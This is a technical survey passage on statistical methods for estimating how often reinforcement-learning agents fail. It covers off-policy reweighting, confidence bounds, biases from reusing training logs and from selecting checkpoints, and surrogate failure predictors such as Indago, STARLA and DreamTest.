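Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, compared three of these repairs on a grid of 15 cells with episodes of 20 steps. The logged policy moved mostly at random and seldom got past a wall, while the policy under evaluation headed for a goal on the other side and had a true average reward of 3.0. With 500 logged episodes, the root mean squared error was 17 for per-step weights, 2.6 for the doubly robust estimate and 2.4 for the situation-and-action weights. More data did not reliably help the per-step weights, whose error was 3.1 with 100 episodes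 and 41 with 200. Adding five fresh runs of the policy under evaluation to the 500 logged episodes cut the error of the situation-and-action weights to 0.5. The task was deliberately hard, since the log barely covered the area that mattered, but an agent that learns a new skill late in training leaves a similar gap in its training log.

For tasks that end in success or failure, *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) bounds the failure rate without multiplying ratios. It calls an action catastrophic if success is impossible afterwards. At each step, the agent might take its first catastrophic action, or bad luck might put it in a hopeless situation. The failure rate is at most the sum of these two chances over all steps. The tester has to work out from the log which actions are catastrophic. Showing that p is below 0.001 over 100 steps requires the two chances together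 to average less than 1 in 100,000 per step.

### Bounds with a stated confidence

A safety decision needs an upper bound on the failure rate as well as an estimate. High-confidence off-policy evaluation computes a lower bound on a policy's expected return that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the return is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, subtracting this bound from 1 gives an upper bound on the failure rate p.

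Standard bounds depend on the largest value a weighted return could take. In a version of Mountain Car with only 20 steps, Thomas and colleagues found that this value was about 2.5 billion, although the largest weighted return in 100,000 episodes was 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that can't be less than 0. Their method lowers any weighted return above a cap, here about 100, to that cap and then bounds the average. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound, 0.154, on the rest.

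That was a great improvement, but the bound was still 0.037 below the estimate. With a gap that size in a pass rate, even a perfect record on 100,000 logged episodes could not rule out a 3% failure rate. Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on a simulator of online advertising, where the new policy got about 12% more clicks than the old one. They needed 2 million logged episodes to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. If clicks are roughly independent, about 2,600 fresh runs of the new policy would have had a 50% chance of showing this.

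Tighter bounds require extra assumptions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares the capped bound with Student's t-test and the bootstrap. The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed. The bootstrap resamples the logged episodes many times and measures how much the average varies. The bootstrap needed the least data. On Mountain Car, all three methods approved a policy worse than the required standard in less than 0.6% of cases, well below the 5% allowed. These low error rates may not hold for rare failures. If no failure in the log has a positive weight, every bootstrap sample gives a failure rate of zero, so the upper bound is also zero.

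### A test of safety bounds during learning

Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, tested whether developers could use such bounds to decide when a policy still in training was good enough to deploy. They also used Mountain Car with shortened episodes. In each of ten rounds, they collected 300 new episodes from a partly trained agent that took a random action 30% of the time. They used 20 of these episodes to train a new policy and 280 to test its safety. The policy passed if the 95% lower bound on its return was above the return of the agent that had supplied the data. They tried three learning methods with three kinds of bootstrap bound, repeated the whole experiment 40 times, and measured each policy's true return by running it for 1,000 episodes.

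Two of the learning methods produced policies that were better than the data. The bounds from a fitted model and from a doubly robust estimate detected this, but the bound from self-normalised weights never did. With Double DQN, one of the two methods, the first two bounds detected the improvement by the fourth round, after about 1,200 logged episodes. Self-normalised weights were most accurate for the third learning method, which imitates the logged agent and so stays close to it.

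The result is encouraging for fitted models, but the conditions were favourable. Mountain Car has only two state variables and three actions, so it is easy to model. Each safety test used new episodes that were not used in training, whereas an ordinary training log has no episodes set aside for testing. Radi and colleagues also defined safety as a better average return than the existing agent's, and a policy can meet that standard while failing catastrophically once in 1,000 episodes.

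### Where reweighting is usable

Reweighting works best when episodes are short, the policies are similar and failures are common. Jiang and Xie report that industry uses it for one-step decisions, such as which item to show a visitor, where the weight is a single ratio rather than a product of many. It can also work for somewhat longer tasks. For example, if an agent fails in 5% of its 20-step episodes and the logged policy took the agent's action 99% of the time, 10,000 logged episodes are about as informative as 8,200 fresh runs and are enough to estimate p to within about 5% of its value. Reweighting is also worth trying where fresh runs would be dangerous or unethical, as in medicine, because there may be no other way to get an estimate.

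Reweighting works worst for rare catastrophic failures. Even a log generated entirely by the final agent would contain very few of them, and any mismatch between the policies reduces that number further. Training logs contain many failures, but these come mostly from early versions of the agent, which failed because they acted differently from the final one. Reweighting correctly gives those episodes weights close to zero, which discards most of the failures that made the log worth using.

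## Biases from training, choosing and judging with the same data

Importance weights do not correct the bias from evaluating the final agent on logged episodes it learned from. This bias would remain even if every logged version had driven exactly like the final agent, on the same kinds of track. Related errors arise when early outcomes determine which tracks the agent tries next, and when developers use test results to pick one of many versions.

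### Judging an agent on the episodes it learned from

Suppose the car can take a bend by braking early or braking late, and either way it crashes 10% of the time. The log contains ten attempts at each, and training keeps whichever manoeuvre has fewer recorded crashes. On average, the kept manoeuvre has a recorded crash rate of 5%, although the car will still crash 10% of the time. The log is accurate, but training favoured the manoeuvre that happened to be luckier in it, so evaluating the agent on the same log makes it look safer than it is.

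Ying and colleagues call this error reuse bias. Let B be the log, π_B the policy that training derives from it, J(π) the true expected return of a policy π, and Ĵ_B(π) the importance-weighted estimate of that return from the log. The reuse bias is

E[Ĵ_B(π_B) − J(π_B)]

where the average runs over all the logs that the same collection process could have produced.

Their first theorem assumes that training finds the policy with the highest estimated return on the log, in which case the bias can't be negative. To see why, let π\* be the policy with the highest true return. On every log, π_B scores at least as well as π\*, because training picked the top scorer. Since π\* does not depend on the log, its average score over many logs is its true return, which is at least as high as that of π_B. So the average score of π_B is at least as high as its average true return. The two are equal only if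 the choice of policy doesn't depend on which log the developers collected. Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*, describe the same optimism for decisions that minimise an estimated cost, and point out that it persists even when each cost estimate is unbiased.

Real training takes many small steps and rarely finds the best policy for its data. The second theorem therefore considers one small step along the estimated gradient, starting from a policy that does not depend on the log. If g is the true gradient of the return, ĝ is its estimate from the log, and α is the step size, then to a first approximation the step raises the return measured on the log by α|ĝ|² and the true return by αĝ·g. The average difference is α(E|ĝ|² − |g|²), which is α times the total variance of ĝ, so any noise in ĝ makes the estimated improvement too optimistic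 on average.

If the return is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, overestimating the return means underestimating the failure rate by the same amount. With an ordinary reward, the theorems apply only to the reward, not to the failure rate. If that reward includes a large penalty for crashing, the estimated failure rate would probably be somewhat too optimistic as well, but there is no guarantee of how much.

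The bias has no general limit. Ying and colleagues prove that, for any log size, the estimated return can be arbitrarily large in some environment while the true return is close to zero. They also measured the bias in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In each of 50 runs per setting, they filled a log with 30 to 50 episodes, trained a small network to maximise the importance-weighted return, and compared that estimate with the network's true return. With 30 episodes, the estimate exceeded the true return by 57% on a 5×5 grid, 204% on an 8×8 grid, and 19 times the true return on a 16×16 grid. Self-normalised weights reduced these figures to 36%, 150% and 5.75 times.

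These logs are tiny compared with a real training log, and more data helps when there are few options. With 1,000 attempts at each braking manoeuvre, the one kept would have a recorded crash rate of about 9.5%. But a neural network can choose among a vast number of behaviours. At the extreme, it could memorise every logged track and avoid whatever action led to a crash there. All the logged crashes would then get a weight of zero, so the estimated failure rate would be zero for a log of any size, even though the network might crash on every new track. Ying and colleagues' upper bound on the error also does not shrink to zero as the log grows.

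The plain failure count does not have this particular bias, because the agent played each episode before learning from it. The bias appears when a tester uses those outcomes to judge a later version of the agent.

Training programs that reuse old episodes face the same dependence. Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2025) call it target bias in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*. They prove that reusing old episodes still makes learning faster if the program limits the weights suitably. A training program can tolerate some bias because it only needs a good direction for the next update, whereas a safety estimate has to get the failure rate itself right.

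Ying and colleagues' remedy also works during training, by adding a penalty equal to the average of |1 − W| over the logged episodes, where W is an episode's importance weight. The penalty keeps the new policy close to the policies that produced the data. On the 8×8 grid with 30 episodes, it cut the relative bias from 204% to 47%. The penalty can't correct an estimate for an agent already trained without it.

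### Why cross-fitting the model is not enough

The doubly robust estimate needs a model fitted on separate episodes, and cross-fitting is the usual way to provide one without wasting data. The tester splits the log into, say, five parts, fits the model on four, uses it to make predictions for the fifth, and repeats this with each of the other parts held out.

This protects the estimate from a model that has memorised its own data, but it does not necessarily remove reuse bias. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this on one-step decisions about who should receive a limited number of treatments or offers. Li learned a decision rule and evaluated it on the same dataset. In eight settings where the true value was known, the ordinary doubly robust estimate overstated it by 6% to 39%. This is the optimizer's curse, in which an option chosen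 for its high estimated value turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated.

Cross-fitting only the outcome model made the error 16% to 36% larger in all eight settings. The learned rule favours people whose outcomes happened to be good. An outcome model fitted to the same data partly fits this luck, so the gap between outcomes and predictions is small and the weights have little to correct. A cross-fitted model is not fitted to those outcomes, so the gap is larger and the correction adds the luck back in. In the driving example, a cross-fitted model would predict more crashes for the favoured manoeuvre than the log contains, and the weights would then wrongly lower that prediction.

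Li reduced the error by 58% to 92% by splitting the data at the level of the policy, which means learning a new rule from four of five parts of the data, evaluating it on the fifth, and repeating this until each part has been used for evaluation. However, the result measures the average performance of the learning procedure, not the performance of one particular rule. Developers of a driving agent would have to train five more agents from a fixed log, and the average failure rate of those five might not be close to that of the agent they intend to deploy.

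The direction of Li's result is better established than its size. Seven of the eight settings used the same data about people and differed only in the simulated outcomes. Li also found no material optimism in three randomised-trial datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the closest match to pass and fail.

### When earlier outcomes decide what the agent tries next

Many training programs use a curriculum, a rule for choosing the next configuration. One sensible rule repeats a track only if the agent has just failed on it. For example, suppose an agent fails on a track with probability 0.5, gets at most two attempts, and doesn't change between them.

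| Outcome | Probability | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fail, then pass | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fail, then fail | 0.25 | 1 |

The expected recorded rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, well below the true rate of 0.5. If the true probability of failure is f, the expected recorded rate is f(1 + f)/2, so when failures are rare, the recorded rate is only slightly more than half the true rate. This bias arises because an unlucky failure leads to another attempt, which tends to lower the average, but a lucky pass ends the attempts before another result can raise it.

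Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general version of this. A program repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample, and each option has a fixed distribution of results. The average recorded for each option is, in expectation, at or below its true mean if two conditions hold. First, if the program would choose an option given its average so far, it would also choose that option if the average were higher and everything else were the same. Second, when the program doesn't choose an option, that option's past results don't affect which other option it picks. Many standard sampling rules meet both conditions.

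In this theorem, "higher" means more of whatever the program selects for. A curriculum that favors failures makes each track's recorded failure rate too low, while one that favors tracks on which the agent does well makes the recorded failure rates too high, because it makes the recorded pass rates too low.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the bias of one option's average:

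bias = −Cov(average, number of samples) / E[number of samples]

In the curriculum example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of attempts is 1.5. The bias is therefore −0.125, which matches the table.

Dividing total failures by total attempts across all tracks removes this bias if every track is equally hard. In the example, the expected 0.75 failures divided by the expected 1.5 attempts gives 0.5. But when tracks differ, the hard ones get more attempts and count too heavily. Suppose the agent never fails on half the tracks and fails half the time on the others, so its true failure rate is 25%. The pooled rate is 30%, while averaging the recorded rates of the tracks gives 18.75%. Counting only the first attempt on each track gives 25%, because no earlier outcome on that track influenced whether the attempt took place. A tester can apply this fix to an existing log if the program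 chose new tracks without regard to earlier outcomes.

Shin and colleagues also show that a stopping rule can push the average the other way. Biagiola and Tonella, for instance, stopped training once the driving agent had passed 100 episodes in a row. An agent that never improves will reach such a streak after about 330 episodes on average if it fails 2% of the time, and after about 3,400 if it fails 5% of the time. In both cases, a tester who counted only the last 100 episodes would put the failure rate at zero.

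Stopping at the first failure, by contrast, overstates the failure rate on average. If a tester runs an agent until it first fails on run N and reports a failure rate of 1/N, the expected value of the reported rate is p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the true failure rate. For an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs, this is about 0.0069, nearly seven times the true rate.

Nie and colleagues compared several remedies in simulations with short data collections. One remedy sampled each chosen option twice, using one result to guide later choices and the other only for the estimate. This removes the bias, but because the estimate uses only half the data, its mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than with no correction. Weighting each result by one over the probability of choosing its option was also unbiased, but its mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times the uncorrected figure. Their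 own method finds the true means that best explain the results, given the choices the program made. It reduced the bias to between 2% and 18% of its original size and also lowered the mean squared error. However, developers have to plan for this method before training starts, because it requires deliberate random noise in the choices and exact knowledge of the selection rule.

### Picking the checkpoint with the best record

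Suppose developers save 50 checkpoints, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any run, and test each one 1,000 times. The chance that a checkpoint shows no failures is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so about 18 of the 50 will have a clean record. If the developers choose one of those 18, it will look perfect but have the same failure rate as the rest. They can only learn this from new runs. They selected the checkpoint for its clean record, but that selection doesn't affect new runs, so another 1,000 would produce one failure on average.

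The usual upper bound on the failure rate is also unreliable when developers use the same runs to choose an agent and to judge it. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound for a single agent is 0.3%. But if all 50 checkpoints fail slightly more than 0.3% of the time, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will have a clean record, and developers who choose it will report a bound that is too low.

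*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes two quantities. One is the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true mean. The other is regret, the gap between the chosen option and the best one available. In the example, regret is zero because all the checkpoints are equally good, but the chosen checkpoint's estimate is still wrong.

Checkpoints usually differ, and then choosing among them helps. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on seven simulated control tasks, 30 times each, and compared three ways to choose a checkpoint: taking the last one, the one with the best average return over recent training episodes, or the one that did best in five separate validation episodes. Validation added about 20% to the computation and found a better checkpoint than either alternative in about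 66% of comparisons. The training episodes were a poor guide, partly because they had already influenced the updates.

Five validation episodes can be enough to rank versions by average return, but they give almost no information about how often the top-ranked version fails. Echevarrieta and colleagues ran every version from 500 other starting states and used those runs, rather than the validation scores, to judge the chosen versions.

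When both real differences and noise are present, a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement of the winner's advantage:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average of the largest of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of candidates. For 50 candidates, κ is about 2.25. Suppose the checkpoints' true failure rates average 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and each checkpoint gets 1,000 test runs. Then h² is about 0.68 and σ is about 1.2 points. The chosen checkpoint will appear to fail about 2.3% of the time but really fail about 3.1% of the time. It is clearly better than the average checkpoint, but its measured failure rate is more than a quarter too low.

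The bias can be larger when developers keep an update only if it appears to beat the current version. If an update is worse than the current version by an amount e, and the comparison has normally distributed noise with standard deviation e, the update will pass 16% of the time. When it passes, it will appear better than the current version by about half of e on average.

### What each remedy costs

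Developers could set aside a fifth of a 100,000-episode training run and never train the agent on it. This removes the reuse bias if they also ignore those episodes' outcomes when choosing tracks, stopping training and selecting a checkpoint. But the 20,000 episodes still come from older versions of the agent, so they need importance weights, which reduce precision. The same simulator time would be enough for 20,000 runs of the final agent. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, those would contain 20 failures on average and give a relative standard error of 22% without weights. Setting episodes aside therefore makes most sense when fresh runs are impossible.

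| Remedy | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside a fifth of the training episodes | 20,000 episodes that the agent can't learn from | Older versions played them, so they need weights |
| Split at the level of the policy, in five parts | Five more agents to train | Describes the training procedure, not the final agent |
| Correct the estimate mathematically | No new runs | Depends on knowing how selection worked |
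| Run a sealed final test | New runs of the final agent | Valid only while nobody acts on the result and tests again |

Splitting can also apply to test data. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions. Scoring the winning prompt on the same questions used to choose it gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value. Their method randomly splits the questions in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. Its average error was at most 0.2 points. As with Li's policy-level splitting, the score measures the performance of a rule for choosing prompts, not of any single prompt.

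The simplest mathematical correction for choosing among 50 checkpoints is to divide the permitted 5% error by 50. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs from 0.3% to about 0.7%. To get back to 0.3%, the developers would need about 2,300 clean runs per checkpoint, or 65,000 extra runs in total. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers tighter intervals that account for the selection, including for top-ranked models on leaderboards. Its theory relies on large-sample approximations, which are doubtful when a checkpoint is expected to fail only once in all its test runs.

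In a sealed final test, the developers finish all training and selection, then run the chosen agent on newly drawn configurations, since it may do better on tracks it has practised. Testing the chosen checkpoint 1,000 more times adds only 2% to the 50,000 runs used to choose it, and if it passes every run, the 0.3% bound is valid. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the developers need about 3,000 runs without a failure, which take 25 hours on one simulator at 30 seconds each.

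The test loses its value if developers respond to a failed attempt by adjusting the agent and trying again until one version passes. Suppose they test ten versions, each with a failure rate just above 0.1%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, even if every test uses new configurations. Developers who want up to ten attempts can keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5% by requiring about 5,300 runs without a failure in each attempt.

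## Learning to predict failures from earlier versions of the agent

A training log rarely gives a trustworthy failure rate for the final agent, but it may still be a good guide to which configurations are hard. A failure predictor is a model that takes a configuration, such as the shape of a track, and estimates how likely the agent is to fail on it. Papers on software testing usually call it a surrogate model. Scoring a track takes about a millisecond, while simulating the agent on it can take tens of seconds, so a tester can score thousands of tracks and run the final agent only on those where it seems likely to fail.

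A reliable agent fails too rarely for a tester to build a predictor by running the final agent on many configurations, recording each pass or failure, and fitting a classifier to the results. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested would need about 22 million runs to fail 200 times, and by then the tester would already have an estimate of p with a relative standard error of 7%.

### Learning from versions that fail more often

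Uesato and colleagues instead learn from earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. They call this the continuation approach. Each training example is a short log entry containing the configuration x, the outcome, and a description θ of the version that played the episode. The description gives the fraction of training completed and, for an agent that explored with added noise, the noise level as a fraction of the maximum. A neural network learns to estimate the probability of failure from x and θ. To score a configuration for the final agent, the tester enters that agent's training fraction and a noise level of zero.

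Including the noise level lets the network attribute some crashes to random actions rather than to the track. Biagiola and Tonella built a similar predictor into a testing tool called Indago, but they gave it only the configuration. They say its predictions can only approximate the agent's true failure probabilities, both because of exploration noise and because the log may be too small or too uniform to represent all the conditions the agent will meet.

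Uesato and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why old failures help. Suppose the true failure probability is a product

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

where g measures how hard the configuration is and h measures how weak the version is. For example, an early version might fail on 20% of its runs on hard tracks and 0.2% of its runs on the others, while the final agent fails on 0.2% and 0.002%. Hard tracks are 100 times as dangerous as the others for both versions, but the early version fails 100 times as often. If one track in ten is hard, collecting 200 failures takes about 9,200 episodes with the early version and about 920,000 with the final agent. In general, if h is r times as large for the early version, and learning g takes a fixed number of failures, the predictor learns g from that version r times faster.

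The log contains little evidence about h for the final agent, because that agent and its immediate predecessors rarely fail. An error in h alone does no harm, however. If the predictor makes h ten times too large, every score for the final agent is ten times too large, and the ranking of the tracks stays the same. The error also cancels when a tester uses the predictor to aim an estimate of p at the hard tracks. The tester then draws track x with probability

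q(x) = P(x) f(x, θ)^α / Σ P(x′) f(x′, θ)^α

where P(x) is the probability of meeting the track in use, the sum runs over all tracks x′, and α is a positive number that the tester chooses. Every term above and below the line contains the factor h(θ)^α, so it drops out. The draw depends only on g, and so do the importance weights P(x)/q(x) that correct for it.

Real failure probabilities don't factorise exactly, because some tracks become easy early in training while others stay hard for a long time. A neural network can represent these differences, but it needs enough failures from each stage of training to learn them.

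### When training replaces one kind of failure with another

The continuation approach assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to the failures in the log. Suppose early versions of the car crash on sharp bends because they brake too late. Training nearly eliminates these crashes, but the car also learns to drive faster and begins to lose control after long straights. One track in ten has a sharp bend, and the final agent fails on 0.01% of its runs there. Another tenth of the tracks have a long straight, and the agent fails on 1% of its runs there. It never fails on the rest. A predictor trained only on the early crashes will rank the tracks with sharp bends as the most likely to cause a failure. A tester who follows this ranking will need about 10,000 runs on average to see a failure, compared with about 990 on randomly drawn tracks.

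The network could use the stage of training to learn about the change if the log contains enough late failures. The log would contain about ten crashes after long straights if the new weakness appeared 10,000 episodes before the end of training, but only about one if it appeared 1,000 episodes before the end. If the final update created the weakness, the log would contain no examples of it.

New failures may be fairly common. All three agents that Xu and colleagues reran failed on some configurations that an earlier version had passed, although chance could explain part of this. The evidence that old failures are still informative comes mostly from searches. Both Uesato and colleagues and Biagiola and Tonella found failures of the final agent faster with a predictor than by random sampling, in every task they tried, so at least some of those failures resembled old ones. But a search can succeed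 without testing the configurations where new failures occur, so these results don't rule out a separate group of new failures.

A tester can partly check the assumption without new runs by fitting the predictor to the earlier episodes and seeing how well it ranks the latest ones. This check is weakest for the most reliable agents because their latest episodes contain few failures.

### How much early training to leave out

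Leaving out early episodes removes the uninformative failures of an agent that still acts at random, but it also removes failures needed to train the predictor. In the earlier example of an agent whose failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1% over 100,000 episodes, dropping the first 10,000 episodes leaves 450 expected failures, and dropping the first half of training leaves only 50.

Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 of roughly 270,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 of roughly 275,000 humanoid episodes, dropping about 44% and 27%. Because θ records the stage of training, the network doesn't have to treat the remaining older episodes as the final agent's.

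Indago's predictor has no such input, so the choice of cut-off matters more. Biagiola and Tonella tried nine cut-offs between 5% and 80%, and chose to drop the first 50% of episodes for an agent that parks a car, 10% for a walking humanoid and 30% for the DonkeyCar driver. They judged each cut-off by how well the resulting predictor recognised failures in a random tenth of the log, excluding only the first 5% of training. This favoured predictors that worked well on versions of the agent from almost all of training, so the best cut-off for predicting the final agent's failures might be later.

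Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give early episodes less weight instead of dropping them. Their tool, STARLA, samples episode i of n with probability

i / (1 + 2 + … + n)

so that the last tenth of training supplies about 19% of the sample and the first tenth about 1%. They then add runs of the final agent. For an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart, they combined 611 logged episodes with 1,500 new runs, and for one that drives in Mountain Car they combined 398 with 1,862. New runs were useful here because both agents fail often. About 35% of the combined episodes for the first agent were failures, and 20% for the second. With a humanoid that fails once in 110,000 runs, there is a 98% chance that 1,862 new runs would all be passes.

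### Small classifiers and nearest neighbours

Uesato and colleagues predicted their driving agent's failures using a network with four layers of 32 units, which took less than five minutes to train on one graphics processor. Indago's classifiers have one to four hidden layers of 32 units. A larger network would probably memorise the data, because each configuration is only 24 or 47 numbers and the log contains few informative failures.

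Failures were so rare for the humanoid that Uesato and colleagues switched to a nearest-neighbour model. A small network first converts each logged pose, together with its θ, into a point described by 16 numbers. For a new pose, the model finds the 32 nearest logged points and gives each a weight that shrinks with distance. The predicted failure probability is

(b + total weight of the neighbours that failed) / (2b + total weight of all the neighbours)

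where b is a pseudocount, a small number that the model learns along with everything else. Suppose b is 0.01 and each neighbour has a weight of 0.5. If all 32 neighbours passed, the prediction is 0.06%. If one of them failed, it rises to 3.2%. If the pose is unlike anything in the log, all the weights are close to zero and the prediction is close to 50%. Unfamiliar poses therefore look dangerous, which makes the tester more likely to try them. This gives some protection against new kinds of failure, but only if they occur on unfamiliar poses. In the earlier example, the log would contain thousands of long straights that older versions had passed.

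### Learning from near misses

Sometimes even the log contains too few failures. Biagiola and Tonella deliberately caused this by making the training tasks easier, for instance by removing the parked cars from the parking task. After they dropped the first 30% of episodes, only 17 parking failures and 13 driving failures remained. They then replaced the pass-or-fail label with a measure of how close each episode came to failure, and trained a regression model to predict it. For driving, the measure is the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road. For the humanoid, it is how close the body came to the height that counts as a fall. For parking, it is the episode's length, because a long episode suggests that the agent struggled.

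With these measures, the model can learn from passes as well as failures. In searches for new failures, regression beat the classifier on driving and the humanoid and matched it on parking. The parking measure is the least convincing of the three because a car that narrowly misses its neighbour but parks quickly would count as safe.

The advantage seems to disappear when the logs contain many failures. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on logs with 132 parking failures, 836 humanoid failures and 663 DonkeyCar failures. The regression model ranked failures less accurately than the classifier on all three.

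### A model that imagines the episode

The predictors described so far, apart from STARLA's, predict directly from the configuration. Xu and colleagues' system, DreamTest, also learns from the observations, actions and rewards recorded at every step. It uses a world model, a neural network that learns how a situation changes in response to actions and can then generate episodes without the simulator.

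Given a track, DreamTest first computes a starting state, which is a list of numbers that summarises the situation. At each step it predicts the agent's next action, such as a steering command, and updates the state using that action and the shape of the track. The update includes a random element, so the same track can produce different imagined episodes. At step t, the model also predicts the probability d_t that the episode ends there and the probability y_t that such an ending is a failure. The score of one imagined episode is

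Σ (1 − d_1) × … × (1 − d_{t−1}) × d_t × y_t

where the sum runs over all steps. Each term is the chance that the episode lasts until step t and ends there, multiplied by the chance that this ending is a failure. The model adds any probability left at the last imagined step to that step's weight. Suppose the imagined car has a 10% chance of stopping at the first step, with an 80% chance that this is a crash, and all other endings fall on the second step, with a 20% chance of a crash. The score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes for each track.

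During training, the model follows logged episodes and learns to predict the next observation, reward and action. It learns about failure only from the last step of each episode, so that it doesn't associate a safe stretch of road with a crash that came much later. Additional penalties train it to keep predicting without real observations, since it will have none when it scores a new track.

The imagined episodes are rough. DreamTest imitates the actions in the log, many of which came from older versions of the agent, and never uses the agent's actual policy. After 30 steps, its error in predicting the humanoid's and the DonkeyCar's observations was only 8% to 9% lower than the error from always guessing the average logged episode. Still, imagining the episode helped for two of the three agents. Xu and colleagues compared the full system with a simple classifier that used the same trained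 network without imagining episodes. On a measure of ranking accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the full system scored 0.39 for DonkeyCar and 0.16 for parking, while the classifier scored 0.18 and 0.12. The scores for the humanoid were nearly the same, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

### How accurately the predictors recognise failures

A predictor's precision is the share of the configurations it flags that are failures, and its recall is the share of all failures that it flags. Biagiola and Tonella reported both for Indago's classifiers, on episodes they held out from the log.

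| Agent | Precision | Recall | Flagged per 100 failures | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24% | 17% | 71 | 17 |
| Humanoid | 62% | 48% | 77 | 48 |
| DonkeyCar | 25% | 12% | 48 | 12 |

The DonkeyCar classifier missed 88% of the failures, and three out of four of its warnings were false. Judging this result requires knowing how common failures were among the held-out episodes, which Biagiola and Tonella do not state. In the last 70% of training, failures made up about 3.3% of episodes for parking, 5.5% for the humanoid and 2.5% for DonkeyCar. If the held-out episodes had similar rates, a flagged configuration was 7 to 11 times as likely to be a failure as a random one.

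The true advantage must have been smaller, because the held-out episodes also came from earlier in training, when failures were more common. If the humanoid had fallen in half the episodes between the 5% and 30% marks, for example, the overall failure rate would have been about 17%, and a precision of 62% would be less than four times that rate. Biagiola and Tonella also appear to have used the same held-out episodes to choose among 36 combinations of cut-off and network size, which would slightly inflate the reported figures.

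They preferred precision to recall because a search can succeed if its few test runs hit failures, even if it misses many others. They selected the classifier with the highest precision among those with at least 10% recall.

STARLA's precision and recall are much higher, at 97% for the pole-balancing agent and 99% for Mountain Car, but its model has an easier task. It classifies a whole episode from the kinds of situation that occur in it, rather than predicting the outcome from the starting configuration. The pole-balancing agent fails if its cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, so an episode in which the cart comes close to that limit already suggests a failure.

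The choice of model also matters. *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ramai, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, replaced Indago's network with boosted decision trees, which add together many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. On Indago's parking log, precision rose from 10% to 44%. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since Ramai tuned the trees extensively and used the network as a baseline.

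### Accuracy on the final agent's own outcomes

Precision and recall depend on where the tester sets the cut-off for a warning. Xu and colleagues therefore tried every cut-off, plotted precision against recall, and measured the area under the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the failure rate. They computed the area twice for each agent, once with the outcomes in the log and once with the outcomes of new runs by the final agent on the same configurations. The table compares DreamTest with Indago's classifier and with a polynomial model, the strongest of the older predictors for the humanoid and DonkeyCar.

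| Agent | Outcomes | Random ranking | Indago's classifier | Polynomial model | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Logged | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.058 | 0.156 |
| Parking | New runs | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.049 | 0.120 |
| Humanoid | Logged | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Humanoid | New runs | 0.066 | 0.149 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| DonkeyCar | Logged | 0.115 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.393 |
| DonkeyCar | New runs | 0.128 | 0.235 | 0.304 | 0.422 |

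DreamTest has the highest area in every row, although its lead over the polynomial model for the humanoid is small enough to be due to chance. More importantly for the continuation approach, DreamTest ranked the final agent's failures in new runs about as well as the logged failures, even though it learned only from the log. For the humanoid, its area was three times the random score in both cases. For DonkeyCar, it was 3.4 times the random score on logged outcomes and 3.3 times on new ones. For parking, the ratio rose from 6 to about 8.6, but the second figure is imprecise because each test set contained only about 14 of the final agent's parking failures.

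This is the most direct evidence that old failures can predict new ones, and the result held even for the humanoid, most of whose logged failures became passes. One likely reason is that many of those labels changed by chance, and a predictor can learn that a pose is risky whether or not the robot fell on a given attempt. The same randomness limits how high any predictor can score. In the earlier example of a humanoid that falls 41% of the time on some poses and never on the others, even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.41. DreamTest's 0.198 looks better against that limit than against a maximum of 1. However, all three agents fail in at least 1% of their runs, so these results don't show that the method would work equally well for an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs.

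Xu and colleagues also ran the final agents on five sets of configurations that were unusual or absent in training. The last column gives the probability that DreamTest ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen pass, which would be 50% for a random ranking.

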